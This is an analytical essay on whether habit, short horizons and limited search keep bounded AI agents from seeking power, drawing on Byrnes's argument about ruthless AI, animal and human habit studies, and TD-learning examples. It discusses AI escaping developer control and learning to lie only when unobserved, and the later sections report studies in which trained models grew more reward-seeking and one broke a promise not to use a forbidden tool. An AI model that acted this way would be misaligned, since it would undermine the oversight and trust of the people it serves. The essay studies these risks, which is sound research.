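# Habits, Short Horizons and Limited Search as Limits on Power-Seeking

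## The claim that bounded agents would not seek power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to take some of the same steps toward them. Money and staying in operation help with almost any project, so an agent may want both, whatever its goals are. Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence rests on this idea. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were bad.

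The idea that agents would seek power is easiest to state for an agent that can work out the consequences of everything it might do, but no real agent can do this. People and animals act largely from habit, look a short way ahead and consider only a few options, and an AI built on the same principles might do the same. Such an agent is *bounded*, meaning that it has limited data, time and computing power for each decision. It might therefore mostly not seek power, because it would never find the strategies that bring power or would fail to carry them out.

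### How a brain-like agent chooses

A *brain-like agent* learns a model of the world, learns from reward what is worth having, and uses both to choose actions. A walk home from work illustrates these parts. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional commuter named Bob, who has just moved to a new town, in experiments on whether people expect others to act from habit.

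In his first week Bob learns which street leads to the bridge and which is a dead end. This knowledge is his world model, and he uses it to predict where he will end up if he turns left. Getting home is also rewarding, and each time a route gets him there, the turns along it gain some credit. After a while he has a stored sense that turning left at the bakery is good. This is a *cached value*, a stored estimate that an agent looks up instead of working out again. When the sight of the bakery is enough to make Bob turn left, without checking again where the turn leads, he has a *habit*.

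*Planning* means choosing an action by simulating its consequences in the world model, which takes a lot of computation. If Bob had three choices at each of ten junctions, he would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, routes to compare, whereas following a habit would take one lookup.

Suppose a shortcut opens and Bob reads about it in the newspaper. If he plans, he can take it the same evening. If he acts from habit, he turns left at the bakery as usual, because he has never been rewarded for turning right. Gershman and colleagues explain that a system that runs on cached values cannot respond to a change until it has directly experienced the results. They describe a study in which rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then paired the food with illness while the lever was absent. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing. Rats with extensive training continued, because they had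 never had a bad result from pressing that would lower its cached value. The same paper cites similar behavior in people using virtual mazes. After nine repetitions, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. In a town that rarely changes, the effort Bob saves on every walk may well be worth the occasional missed shortcut.

An agent can also mix the two methods. Bob might imagine the new path as far as the bridge and then rely on his stored sense that the bridge is a good place to be. An agent's *planning depth* is the number of steps it simulates before it uses cached values.

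Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a more detailed account in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6: Big picture of motivation*. In his model, one part of the brain produces a thought, such as "I'll take the new path". Learned predictors then estimate what the thought will lead to, and inborn circuits combine those estimates with signals such as pain and hunger to rate the thought as good or bad overall. A thought rated good stays and starts to control the muscles, while one rated bad disappears and is replaced by another. Byrnes presents this as his own view and says that neuroscientists have no consensus on it. If he is right, the new path has to occur to Bob before his brain can judge it.

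### Convergent strategies, power, horizon and search

A *convergent strategy* is a means that serves a wide range of final goals. Getting a car would be one for Bob. It would take him home, to the gym or to the sea, so he has a reason to want it before he has decided where to go. *Power* is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from one's present position, so Bob has more of it with a car than on foot.

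Whether a van or a boat would give Bob more power depends on where he wants to go. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but notes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He adds that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

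An agent's power also depends on how well it chooses. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats a bounded agent as a procedure that takes in a goal and returns a way of acting, and the agent's power rises as the procedure improves. In one of his examples, a weaker procedure gets the agent the best of three random draws and a better one gets it the best of five. If the draws are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected result rises from 0.75 to about 0.83, although the agent's surroundings have not changed. So a bounded agent has a convergent strategy that a perfect agent lacks, which is to get better at choosing.

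A *horizon* is how far into the future outcomes count in an agent's choice. It differs from planning depth, which is how many steps ahead the agent simulates. Suppose Bob would have to save for two years to buy a car. With a horizon of one month, he could understand the savings plan perfectly and still turn it down, because having a car two years from now doesn't matter to him. With a horizon of ten years and a planning depth of three steps, he would want the car but might never simulate far enough to see how to get it.

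*Search* is the process of generating possible actions and checking where they lead. Its width is the number of options the agent considers, and its depth is how far ahead the agent follows them. Agents keep search manageable by *pruning*, or dropping a branch of possible futures without following it to the end. Bob prunes when he thinks of asking the bank for a loan, finds the thought of the paperwork unpleasant, and moves on before he gets as far as thinking about the car.

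### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes argued that a brain-like artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default be *ruthless*, meaning indifferent to other people's welfare and to norms except where they affect its own goals.

Byrnes starts with an AI that can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new scientific paradigm. An AI that acted at random would have almost no chance of doing either, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation of skilled humans, which he takes to be the main source of large language models' abilities. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about how the future turns out and searches for actions that fulfil them. Brain-like agents work in the second way, by learning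 from reward and planning with a model.

An agent that uses this kind of search is ruthless because it judges actions only by whether they lead to what it desires. If all Bob wants is to get home early, and his neighbour has left a car unlocked with the key inside, then taking the car beats walking. It matters that the car belongs to someone else only if this affects something Bob wants. In the same way, Byrnes expects an agent that learns "it's bad to lie" to end up with "it's bad to get caught lying". He also says that people who built such agents in the 2010s found them ruthless by default whenever they worked at all. He thinks humans mostly aren't like this because evolution gave them social instincts.

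Two steps look open to challenge. The first is the claim that there are only two explanations. Byrnes told a reader who asked about it that if another plausible route to superintelligence existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is decent evidence about the state of the field, but well short of proof. The second is the inference from search to indifference. A commenter on the post pointed out that a planner maximises an internal evaluation of concepts it has learned, and that it could value concepts such as loyalty or promise-keeping. Byrnes would accept that such an agent is possible, since he thinks humans are roughly an example. But he denies that anyone yet knows how to design a reward function that reliably produces one, and this is most of what he means by "default".

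### The objection

Another commenter accepted that ruthless calculation "works well in the limit" but doubted that real agents get near the limit. The commenter compared a perfect consequentialist to the frictionless sphere of a physics problem, which is simple to describe and hard to make. The commenter's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It would not have given up a pawn to save humanity, but it would not have bribed a judge either, because it searched only over chess moves. The commenter also argued that evolution did not build ruthless calculators, so something more like human morality must have worked better with limited data and computation.

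The comment is only a few lines long. With the account of brain-like agents filled in, it can support this argument:

1. An agent has to find a convergent strategy before it can follow one.
2. Finding one takes deep or wide search, because the payoff lies many steps away or the first step looks nothing like what the agent usually does.
3. Brain-like agents rely mostly on cached values and on shallow, narrow search.
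4. So brain-like agents will mostly not find convergent strategies.

The argument is strong for cases like Bob's savings plan, where every early step is a small loss and the gain comes at the end. It is weaker for convergent strategies that bring quick gains. For example, carrying some cash is useful for many goals, and Bob could learn to do it by trial and error, without deep search. Premise 2 is therefore true of some strategies and false of others, so the argument's conclusion depends on whether it is true of the dangerous ones.

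The word "mostly" in the conclusion also deserves some suspicion, because an agent that mostly overlooks a strategy could still find it eventually. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions a day and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding some strategy each time. If the chances are independent, it has about a 97% chance of finding the strategy within a year. They probably aren't independent, since an agent that relies on habit thinks the same few thoughts every day and may miss the same thing every time.

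### Caring, finding and carrying out

Bob's neighbour still has the unlocked car, and Bob still walks home. At least three explanations are possible. He may have considered taking the car and decided against it because he cares about his neighbour. He may never have thought of it. Or he may have decided to take it but, being tired, turned left at the bakery out of habit. An observer who only saw him walking could not tell which was right.

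Arguments about power-seeking often conflate whether an agent would choose to seek power with whether it could plan how to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known 2012 definition of instrumental convergence for moving too quickly from the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue power. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He also mentions, but sets aside, the assumption in many of these arguments that artificial agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising them. The objection from bounded agents concerns this assumption. It would apply even to someone with no scruples about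 robbing banks, if he were bad enough at thinking of the robbery or planning his escape.

Habits, short horizons and limited search mainly affect whether Bob finds a strategy and carries it out, and none of them makes him care about his neighbour. Limited search keeps him from thinking of the neighbour's car. Habit can do the same, and can also lead him to take the old route after he has made up his mind. With a short horizon, he may find and understand a slow plan but have no reason to start it or keep going.

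The commenter's two examples therefore support different conclusions. Deep Blue did not bribe judges because bribery lay outside its search, so that example concerns which plans an agent can find. The remark about evolution concerns what an agent cares about, since it suggests that limits on data and computation favour agents with something like morality. If that were true in general, bounded AI systems might come to care about people without anyone designing them to. Byrnes instead says that evolution built a brain that runs on reward learning and planning, and gave it an unusual reward function that makes people care about each other. An AI's reward function is part of the algorithm that its programmers write, so the AI's own learning will not supply one. This argument seems right for systems whose designers write the reward function by hand. It would be weaker for systems that came out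 of a long evolutionary process of their own, but Byrnes says reinforcement learning does not normally work that way.

He replies to the rest of the objection that his argument doesn't depend on agents being perfect. A planning agent can make mistakes and still be ruthless, and perfect consequentialism is impossible with bounded computing power anyway. He also doesn't think narrow competence like Deep Blue's gives lasting protection. A ruthless Bob who has failed to notice the car for a year is not a good neighbour, because he will take it the first day he notices it if he thinks he can get away with it, whereas a Bob who cares would still leave it alone.

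Byrnes grants in the comments that humans are not smart and strategic enough about long-term planning to be very effective ruthless consequentialists. Yet in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* he is dissatisfied with the explanation that people avoid ruthless power-seeking because they "just aren't smart and reflective enough". The two statements are compatible, because poor planning makes a ruthless agent less successful but does not explain why most people aren't ruthless.

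Still, the distinction between an imperfect agent and a caring one does not fully answer the objection. Byrnes describes a ruthless agent that is being kind for the moment as "constantly entertaining the idea" of betrayal and deciding against it for now. An agent that ran mostly on habit would not do that. It would stay kind as long as kindness kept bringing good results, and it might miss a good opportunity for betrayal without ever considering it, much as Bob still turned left at the bakery after the new path opened.

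The counterargument is that these limits are a matter of degree, so an agent with more thinking time and computing power could search deeper and wider and rely less on habit. The commenter who raised the objection partly concedes this, saying that an AI that could do useful AI research and aimed to be ruthlessly calculating could improve itself until it came very close to the ideal.

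## What habits can and cannot carry

Bob missed the new path because turning right had never brought him a reward. An agent that ran on habit would likewise miss any route to power that was as unfamiliar as that path. But Bob also goes to work each morning out of habit, and his work brings him money, which helps with almost anything he might want. He is following a convergent strategy without weighing it up. Which other strategies could become habits depends on how habits form.

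### How reward becomes a cached value

Computer scientists and neuroscientists often use *temporal-difference learning* to describe how an agent builds up cached values. The agent keeps a number, V, for each situation it meets, which is its estimate of the reward to come from there. Whenever it moves from a situation s to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way, it corrects the number for s:

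V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket contains the *prediction error*, the gap between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of this gap the agent closes in each update. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

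Suppose Bob passes the bakery, then the bridge, and then arrives home, which is worth 10 to him. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every value start at 0. On the first walk, the bakery's value stays at 0 because the bridge has no value yet, but when Bob gets home, the bridge's value rises from 0 to 5. On the second walk, the bridge is already worth 5 when he reaches it, so the bakery's value rises to 2.25, and then the bridge's value rises to 7.5 when he gets home. After many walks, the bridge's value is close to 10 and the bakery's is close to 9.

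A variant, Q-learning, keeps a separate number for each action in each situation, such as turning left at the bakery. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest number. Bob could then get home without knowing where the streets lead. An agent with a planning depth of zero can therefore act in ways that pay off many steps later, as long as it has often been through the same situations before.

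Psychologists disagree about whether habits rely on cached values. In the classic definition, a habit is a direct link from a stimulus to a response, and the agent looks up no value. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) discusses this definition alongside the cached-value account and several newer rivals. In both main accounts, past rewards rather than present goals shape what the agent does.

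### What devaluation tests measure

In a *devaluation* test, the rats that kept pressing a lever for food that had made them ill behaved as the formula predicts, because a rat corrects the value of pressing only when it presses and experiences the result.

The persistence depends on how experimenters usually run the test. The lever delivers no food, so the rat gets no direct reminder that the food is now bad. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that when pressing does deliver the spoiled food, extensively trained rats cut back about as quickly as modestly trained ones. Rats with damage to the brain network for goal-directed action are slower to stop, which suggests that the quick correction comes partly from planning.

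Balleine and Dezfouli also doubt that a failed devaluation test always reveals a habit. A rat might keep pressing because it is confused, has forgotten, or can't connect what it knows about the lever with what it now feels about the food. They would like positive signs of habit as well, such as greater speed.

The test covers a habit that has gone bad, which an agent discovers by continuing the habit. Continuing it doesn't reveal a better option elsewhere. If Bob's usual street floods, he will get wet feet and learn, but he won't find out about the new path by following his routine. So an agent that runs on habit corrects its mistakes much more reliably than it notices opportunities, including opportunities to gain power.

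Another of their experiments tested what brings an action to mind. They trained rats to alternate strictly between two actions, each for its own food, and then withheld both foods until the rats gave up. When they then delivered some of the first food for free, the rats performed the second action, which had usually come next. They would have performed the first if the food had reminded them of the action that used to earn it. In related experiments, spoiling the food that an action earned made rats perform that action less vigorously, but a cue could still prompt it. It seems that past routine determined which action occurred to the rats, and the food's current value determined how hard they worked at it.

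### Habits in people

The kind of habits researchers study in rats have been hard to produce in human volunteers. In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023), Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues call them "notoriously hard to induce" and cite a 2018 report by Sanne de Wit and colleagues that repeated attempts to create them by overtraining had failed.

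More recent experiments have had more success by rushing people. Frölich and colleagues describe one by Hardwick and colleagues, in which one group practised matching four signals to four keys for 4,000 trials over four days, while another group practised for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the signals. When people had very little time to respond, the heavily trained group mistakenly pressed the old keys more often than the other group did, but the groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds.

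Frölich and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with 100 people, who unknowingly practised a repeating sequence of 12 key presses. On some trials, participants had to choose quickly between two keys, one of which often gave a higher reward. The practised sequence biased their choices, more so in people who had learned it well, but participants still chose mostly based on the rewards.

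These results weaken the hope that habit alone would restrain an agent. They suggest that a person given a little over half a second can plan around an old habit even while the habit remains in place, and seizing power rarely has to happen faster than that. The tasks were simple, though, and the experimenters had told people that the rules had changed. Bob is in the same position as those people if he has a newspaper in his hand, but without one he has no reason to think about the path, even though he has all evening to do so.

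A second line of research uses a gambling game called the *two-step task*. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) gave a version of it to 15 people in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*. Each trial began with a choice between keys A and B. Key A led to the first of two slot machines 70% of the time and otherwise to the second, and key B did the reverse. At the machine, the player pressed A or B again and either won money or didn't. Each choice at each machine paid out with a probability of 0.7 or 0.2, and these probabilities occasionally changed at random.

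Suppose a player presses A, which usually leads to the first machine, but lands on the second and wins. If she plans, she will lean towards B, because B usually leads to the second machine. If she relies on cached values, she will lean towards A, because she pressed A before the win. Over 270 trials each, the players showed a mixture of both patterns, as people in earlier studies had.

Many researchers took the mixture as a sign of two systems, one that plans and one that looks up cached values. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare have since argued that people plan almost all the time when they understand the game properly, and that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the rules can look as if she were acting partly from habit. Balleine and Dezfouli agree that it can be hard to tell what players have learned. Frölich and colleagues add that the odds keep changing, which makes it hard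 for habits to form, and that the supposedly habitual part of people's play has not correlated with other measures of habit.

### Habits as parts of plans

Dezfouli and Balleine explain the mixture differently. They think a habit is often a sequence of actions that the agent has joined into one unit, or *chunk*, and that a planner chooses whole chunks. For example, someone who decides to eat at the restaurant across the road starts a "crossing the road" chunk. She walks to the crossing, looks left and crosses, then plans again when the menu arrives.

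Dezfouli and Balleine tested this with the second key press. Suppose a player has just won by pressing A and then B. On the next trial she presses A again but lands on the other machine. If she is using cached values, she has no special reason to press B, because she won on a different machine. If she is carrying out "A, then B" as a chunk, she will press B anyway. Players who had won and repeated their first choice did tend to repeat the second one too, even on the other machine. Dezfouli and Balleine don't claim to have ruled out every cached-value account, and a later study by Morris and Cushman, which Melnikoff and colleagues describe, found signs of both mechanisms.

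Chunks change how habit affects the argument about power, because they let an agent plan further ahead while comparing fewer options. Instead of comparing 59,049 routes through ten junctions, Bob can compare the three ways across town that he already knows by heart, each ten turns long. If he can plan three chunks ahead, he can plan a trip of thirty turns. An agent with many good habits may therefore get more out of a little planning than a beginner gets out of a lot.

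*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that used the same network to turn intentions into movements for both its habits and its goals. The habits came quickly from what the robot saw. The robot had to search for an intention that would achieve a goal it had never trained on, but it could reuse movements it had already learned. A company manager who has never taken over a rival may likewise already know how to raise money, hire lawyers and read accounts.

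The drawback is that an agent doesn't check its surroundings in the middle of a chunk, as the players on the wrong machine showed. A plan made of long chunks would go wrong against an opponent who reacts halfway through one.

### What trial and error never finds

Without a planner or a teacher, an agent can form habits only from things it has tried. Alexander Turner gives an example in which an agent chooses among a trillion actions. Two of them lead to chocolate, half of the rest lead to candy, and the others lead to a hug. Suppose only the chocolate brings a reward, and the agent learns by Q-learning.

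At first the agent has no reason to prefer any action, so it picks at random and has a 2 in a trillion chance of getting chocolate on each try. After a million tries, the chance that it has found chocolate is about 2 in a million. Until it does, every reward, value and prediction error is 0, so it learns nothing from its failures. Making the chocolate a thousand times better wouldn't help, because the agent has never tasted it.

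With unlimited tries, the agent would find the chocolate and learn to choose it. On average it needs 500 billion tries, which would take about 16,000 years at one per second but less than six days in a simulator that runs a million per second. So the protection is very strong for an agent that learns only from acting in the real world, and much weaker for one that trains in a fast simulation containing the same opportunity.

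A plan with twenty steps and four options at each step has 4²⁰ versions, or about 1.1 trillion. If only two of them work and the reward comes at the end, a trial-and-error learner has to search for those two among all the rest, as in the chocolate problem. If every correct step brings a small reward, the learner needs at most four tries per step, or 80 in total. A coup is like the first case, because a plotter who gets only halfway usually goes to prison. Building a business is closer to the second, since a shop with ten customers already makes some money.

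This is the best support for the objection from bounded agents. It also shows that much depends on whether the steps toward power are rewarded along the way.

### Cached aversion to harm

Experience can also teach an agent to avoid an action. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) uses this to explain a puzzle about moral judgment. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a large man falls onto the track and stops it. People are much less willing to approve of pushing him off a footbridge than of flipping a switch that drops him through a trapdoor, although he dies and the five survive in both cases.

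Crockett proposes that cached values explain part of the difference. Children who push or hit others get punished and see their victims' distress, and adults tell them not to do it, so pushing a person acquires a negative value. Flipping a switch has no such history. Crockett also proposes that inborn reflexes make people hold back when they expect something horrible. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found evidence of such aversion in 2012. They asked people to act out violence they knew was harmless, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer, and the participants' bodies still showed signs of stress.

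If Bob has a cached aversion to taking other people's things, he might notice an unlocked car, feel that taking it is bad and walk on. He would do so even if the car would get him home early and nobody would ever know. To someone watching, this would look just like caring about his neighbour, and in daily life it may be nearly as good.

But the aversion attaches to an action in a certain kind of situation, so a new way of doing the same harm may not trigger it, as in the trapdoor example. An AI system with a strong aversion to deleting other people's files might have none to changing a setting that causes another program to delete them. If lying has had bad consequences for an agent only when it was caught, it may learn a negative value for lying under supervision and a positive one for lying unobserved. Byrnes expects much the same.

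Planning can also weaken an aversion. Crockett notes that an agent can retrain its cached values on imagined experience, which would let moral habits adapt when the world changes, but the same process could remove a useful habit. Suppose an action has a cached value of −10, and the agent repeatedly imagines it turning out well, at +5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises above zero on the eleventh rehearsal, even if the agent has never taken the action. In the model Crockett uses, a cached value is also only one input to the decision, so a large enough expected benefit can outweigh it even while the value is negative.

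### How money becomes worth having

Suppose an agent has no world model and never plans. It is sometimes offered a small job, which pays one coin and takes effort worth −1. If it turns the job down, it rests, which is worth 1. It can spend a coin on bread worth 6, coffee worth 10 or a bus ride worth 8. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9 again, and let the values of the job and the coin start at 0. Someone makes the agent take the job for the first three rounds. Each round ends when it spends the coin.

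| Round | Purchase | Value of taking the job, after the round | Value of holding a coin, after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bread (6) | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Coffee (10) | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | Bus ride (8) | 2.7 | 7.25 |
| 4 | Bread (6) | 4.1 | 6.6 |

After the first round, the job looks like a mistake, because the agent worked for a coin that had no value to it yet. Buying the bread gives the coin some value, and in the next round some of that value passes back to the job. After the third round, the job is worth more than resting, so in the fourth the agent takes it unprompted. It now works for money out of habit, without ever having looked even one step ahead.

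The coin also speeds up later learning. If the agent picks up a coin from the pavement by accident, that one success raises the value of picking up coins from 0 to about 3, before the agent has bought anything with it. Any new method of getting money can gain value in the same way.

A habit of earning money is more durable than a habit of earning a single reward, because money serves many ends and stays useful when any one of them disappears. Serving many ends is also what makes money convergent. If bread made the agent ill, a habit of working for bread vouchers would become pointless. But a coin spent equally often on bread, coffee and bus rides would fall in average worth only from 8 to 6, even if the agent kept buying bread as often as before.

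Psychologists call something like the coin a *conditioned reinforcer*, meaning that an animal will work for it because it has led to rewards before. In the 1930s John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put tokens into a machine that gave them grapes, and the chimpanzees then worked to get tokens.

In the table, the coin is only a means, and the agent still spends it. A designer could make the coin an end by mistake, by rewarding the agent for having it. Suppose people who score the agent's behavior give it 2 points for every step on which it has money, because they think having money is a good sign. If the only thing to buy is a single treat worth 10, the agent will never buy it, because holding the coin forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20.

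### Choices, allies and borrowed strategies

People and animals also seem to like having options. Charles Catania found that pigeons preferred having two keys to peck over having one, even when the food was the same. Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado found that people liked a signal more when it meant they would choose than when it meant a computer would choose for them, even though choosing won them no more money.

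Cached values could produce this preference for choice. If an option's worth is a random number between 0 and 1, a single option is worth 0.5 on average and the better of two is worth about 0.67. An animal that has often picked the better of two would come to value situations with a choice, and might keep doing so in an experiment where the choice makes no difference. Evolution could also have built the preference in directly. Under either explanation, the animal keeps its options open without working out what they are for, and these experiments don't settle which explanation is correct.

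Something similar may happen with allies. Melnikoff and colleagues report a study by Hackel and colleagues in which people returned to partners who had rewarded them before, regardless of what they now knew about how useful those partners were. People can build up a circle of helpful contacts this way, and gain some power, just by going back to whoever treated them well.

An agent may need almost no search to copy a strategy that would take a great deal of search to discover. If someone had shown the agent one of the two chocolate actions, it would have needed one try instead of 500 billion. Crockett cites evidence that learning values by watching others uses some of the same brain structures as learning them first-hand.

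A chess program can play well by copying the results of another program's search. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on ten million games, with move evaluations from Stockfish, a chess program that searches. Their network played at grandmaster level in fast online games against people without doing any search itself. Stockfish had done the searching in advance, and the network had stored the results in a form that also worked in positions it had never seen. A situation can therefore be familiar enough for a learned habit to work even when its details are new, as they soon are in almost every chess game.

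Later work complicated the example. Erik Jenner and colleagues looked inside the network of another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, and found that it represented good moves some way ahead and used them to choose the current one. A network can apparently learn to plan a little within what looks from outside like a single lookup.

An AI system that learns by imitating people picks up their restraint along with their skills. Most people, most of the time, don't try to take over anything, and a system that copied them faithfully wouldn't either. But people also write histories of coups and guides to corporate takeovers, and a system trained on these has examples to copy that it could never have found by trial and error.

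### What varied training reinforces

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. As with habits, this can spread a behavior that no one, including the model, chose.

Biologists have a formula for this kind of change, the Price equation. If z is how much of some trait an individual has, and w is its success at reproducing, the average of z changes by

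Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term is *selection*, which makes traits correlated with success more common. The second is *transmission*, which covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring. For a language model, answers replace individuals. Suppose half of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader wants and score 0.8 on average, while the other half don't and score 0.6. If training reweights the answers in proportion to their scores, the share that involve guessing grows from 50% to about 57% in one round. This happens whether guessing caused the higher scores or was only correlated with whatever did.

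*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the formula on a model learning to solve school maths problems. The traits were patterns of activity at the model's twelfth layer. The experimenters let training change only the later layers, so the same text always produced the same patterns, and any change in a pattern's average had to come from selection. Each pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of this change, but the size and course of the change varied.

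Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a similar but broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research use it to predict that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

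If a model trains for 1,000 rounds in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced at most 10 times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

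A strategy that works in most environments is, almost by definition, a convergent strategy. Varied training could therefore push a model towards convergent strategies even if the model never looked ahead to see why they were useful. But training can only reinforce what the model sometimes does. If the model initially uses a strategy in one answer in a trillion, that strategy will probably never come up in training and so never be reinforced. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes training as "rich-get-richer", because behaviors that are common at the start gain the most. Since language models start by imitating people, this favors strategies that are common in human writing.

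There is some evidence that reward-seeking does become more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training from different stages of one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the first copy then used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

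The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. The researchers also tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, and then could not finish the job without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a far larger effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one. As a check, the researchers measured a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

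This experiment resembles a devaluation test. The researchers changed what the model believed about the outcome without letting it practice earning the new reward. A model acting purely from habit would have carried on as before, like the rats at the lever, but the late versions of o3 changed their behavior to suit the new belief. The analogy is imperfect because training on documents alters the model itself, which is more intrusive than handing Bob a newspaper. Still, the result suggests that repeated reward had taught the model something more flexible than a fixed response.

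In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes exploiting a flaw in the scoring from reasoning about what would score well. An AI playing a boat-racing game once drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader and so could not reason about one. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, works out what would score well and then does it. It may do this reasoning out of habit, but the answer is new each time. If so, reward can turn a small piece of planning into a routine, and an agent that mostly runs on habit could still plan whenever it had learned that planning is rewarded.

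The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Both results could be right, since the two models were trained differently and the framework gives reason to expect differences between training runs. For now, the evidence that the grader gap grows comes from one training run of one company's model.

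### Familiar and one-off strategies

A convergent strategy can become a habit through reward only if the agent repeatedly faces the same sort of situation, at least occasionally does the useful thing, and is better off for it. Earning money easily meets these conditions, as do staying on good terms with helpful people, preferring situations that offer a choice, and pleasing whoever assigns the scores. An agent doesn't need deep or wide search for any of these strategies, so the second premise of the argument from bounded agents is false for them.

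Staying in operation is less straightforward. An agent that is switched off for good learns nothing from it, because it has no later moment in which to correct a value. But training often restarts the agent after every ending. A program learning a video game may lose thousands of lives, and each loss cuts off the points it could still have won, so the moves that led to the loss get low values. The program could then carry a habit of avoiding endings into a setting where the ending is permanent, if the two settings looked alike to it.

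Habit does not help an agent carry out a new strategy that it can try only once, such as overthrowing a government or escaping its developers' control. The agent gets no practice, the early steps may bring only losses, and a failed attempt may be the last. It would have to plan the strategy or copy it from someone who had succeeded, and a copied plan might not fit the new circumstances.

Many routes to power fall in between, because they consist of familiar steps. A shopkeeper who opens a second shop because the first did well, and a third because the second did, may one day own a thousand shops and have considerable influence over the towns they are in, without having wanted that influence. An agent with a habit of acquiring things could gain power the same way, as long as each step resembled the one before. Once rivals or regulators responded in ways it had never met, its habits would stop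 being a good guide, and its success would depend on how far ahead it could look and how much it cared about the outcomes it foresaw.

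## How a short horizon changes which actions pay

Suppose an agent can take over a warehouse. Doing so uses 5 units of resources now and brings in 1 extra unit at every later step. An agent that will run for a long time comes out ahead, whatever it wants the extra resources for. An agent with a short horizon may turn the warehouse down, but people use "short horizon" for at least three different limits. The agent may discount later rewards heavily, it may be unable to simulate far enough ahead to see the gain, or its developers may have trained it only on short tasks. Greater capability would not remove all of these limits.

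### The warehouse under each limit

For an agent that discounts, the first extra unit of income is worth γ, the next is worth γ², and so on, for a total of γ/(1 − γ). The agent gains by taking the warehouse if this total is more than 5, which requires γ to be above 5/6, or about 0.83. With γ at 0.8, the income is worth 4 and the agent declines. At 0.9 it is worth 9, and at 0.99 it is worth 99.

More intelligence would not by itself change γ, because γ is part of what the agent wants, but it could make a takeover worthwhile for an impatient agent. An agent with a γ of 0.8 that became much better at planning would mostly get better at collecting early rewards, but it might also find a cheaper way to get the warehouse. If the cost fell from 5 to 3, it would be less than the 4 that the income is worth to the agent.

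A planner that doesn't discount but can only simulate a few steps subtracts 5 for taking the warehouse and adds 1 for each later step it can simulate. The total is 0 with five later steps and 1 with six. If more computing power lets the planner simulate six later steps instead of five, it will take the warehouse even though its goals haven't changed.

The planner may not need to look that far ahead if it has a cached value. Suppose it simulates one step, to the moment when it holds the warehouse, and then looks up a stored estimate of how much better its prospects are with a warehouse than without one. If the estimate is more than 5, it takes the warehouse. It could have learned this estimate from holding warehouses before, just as an agent that has often spent coins learns to value them.

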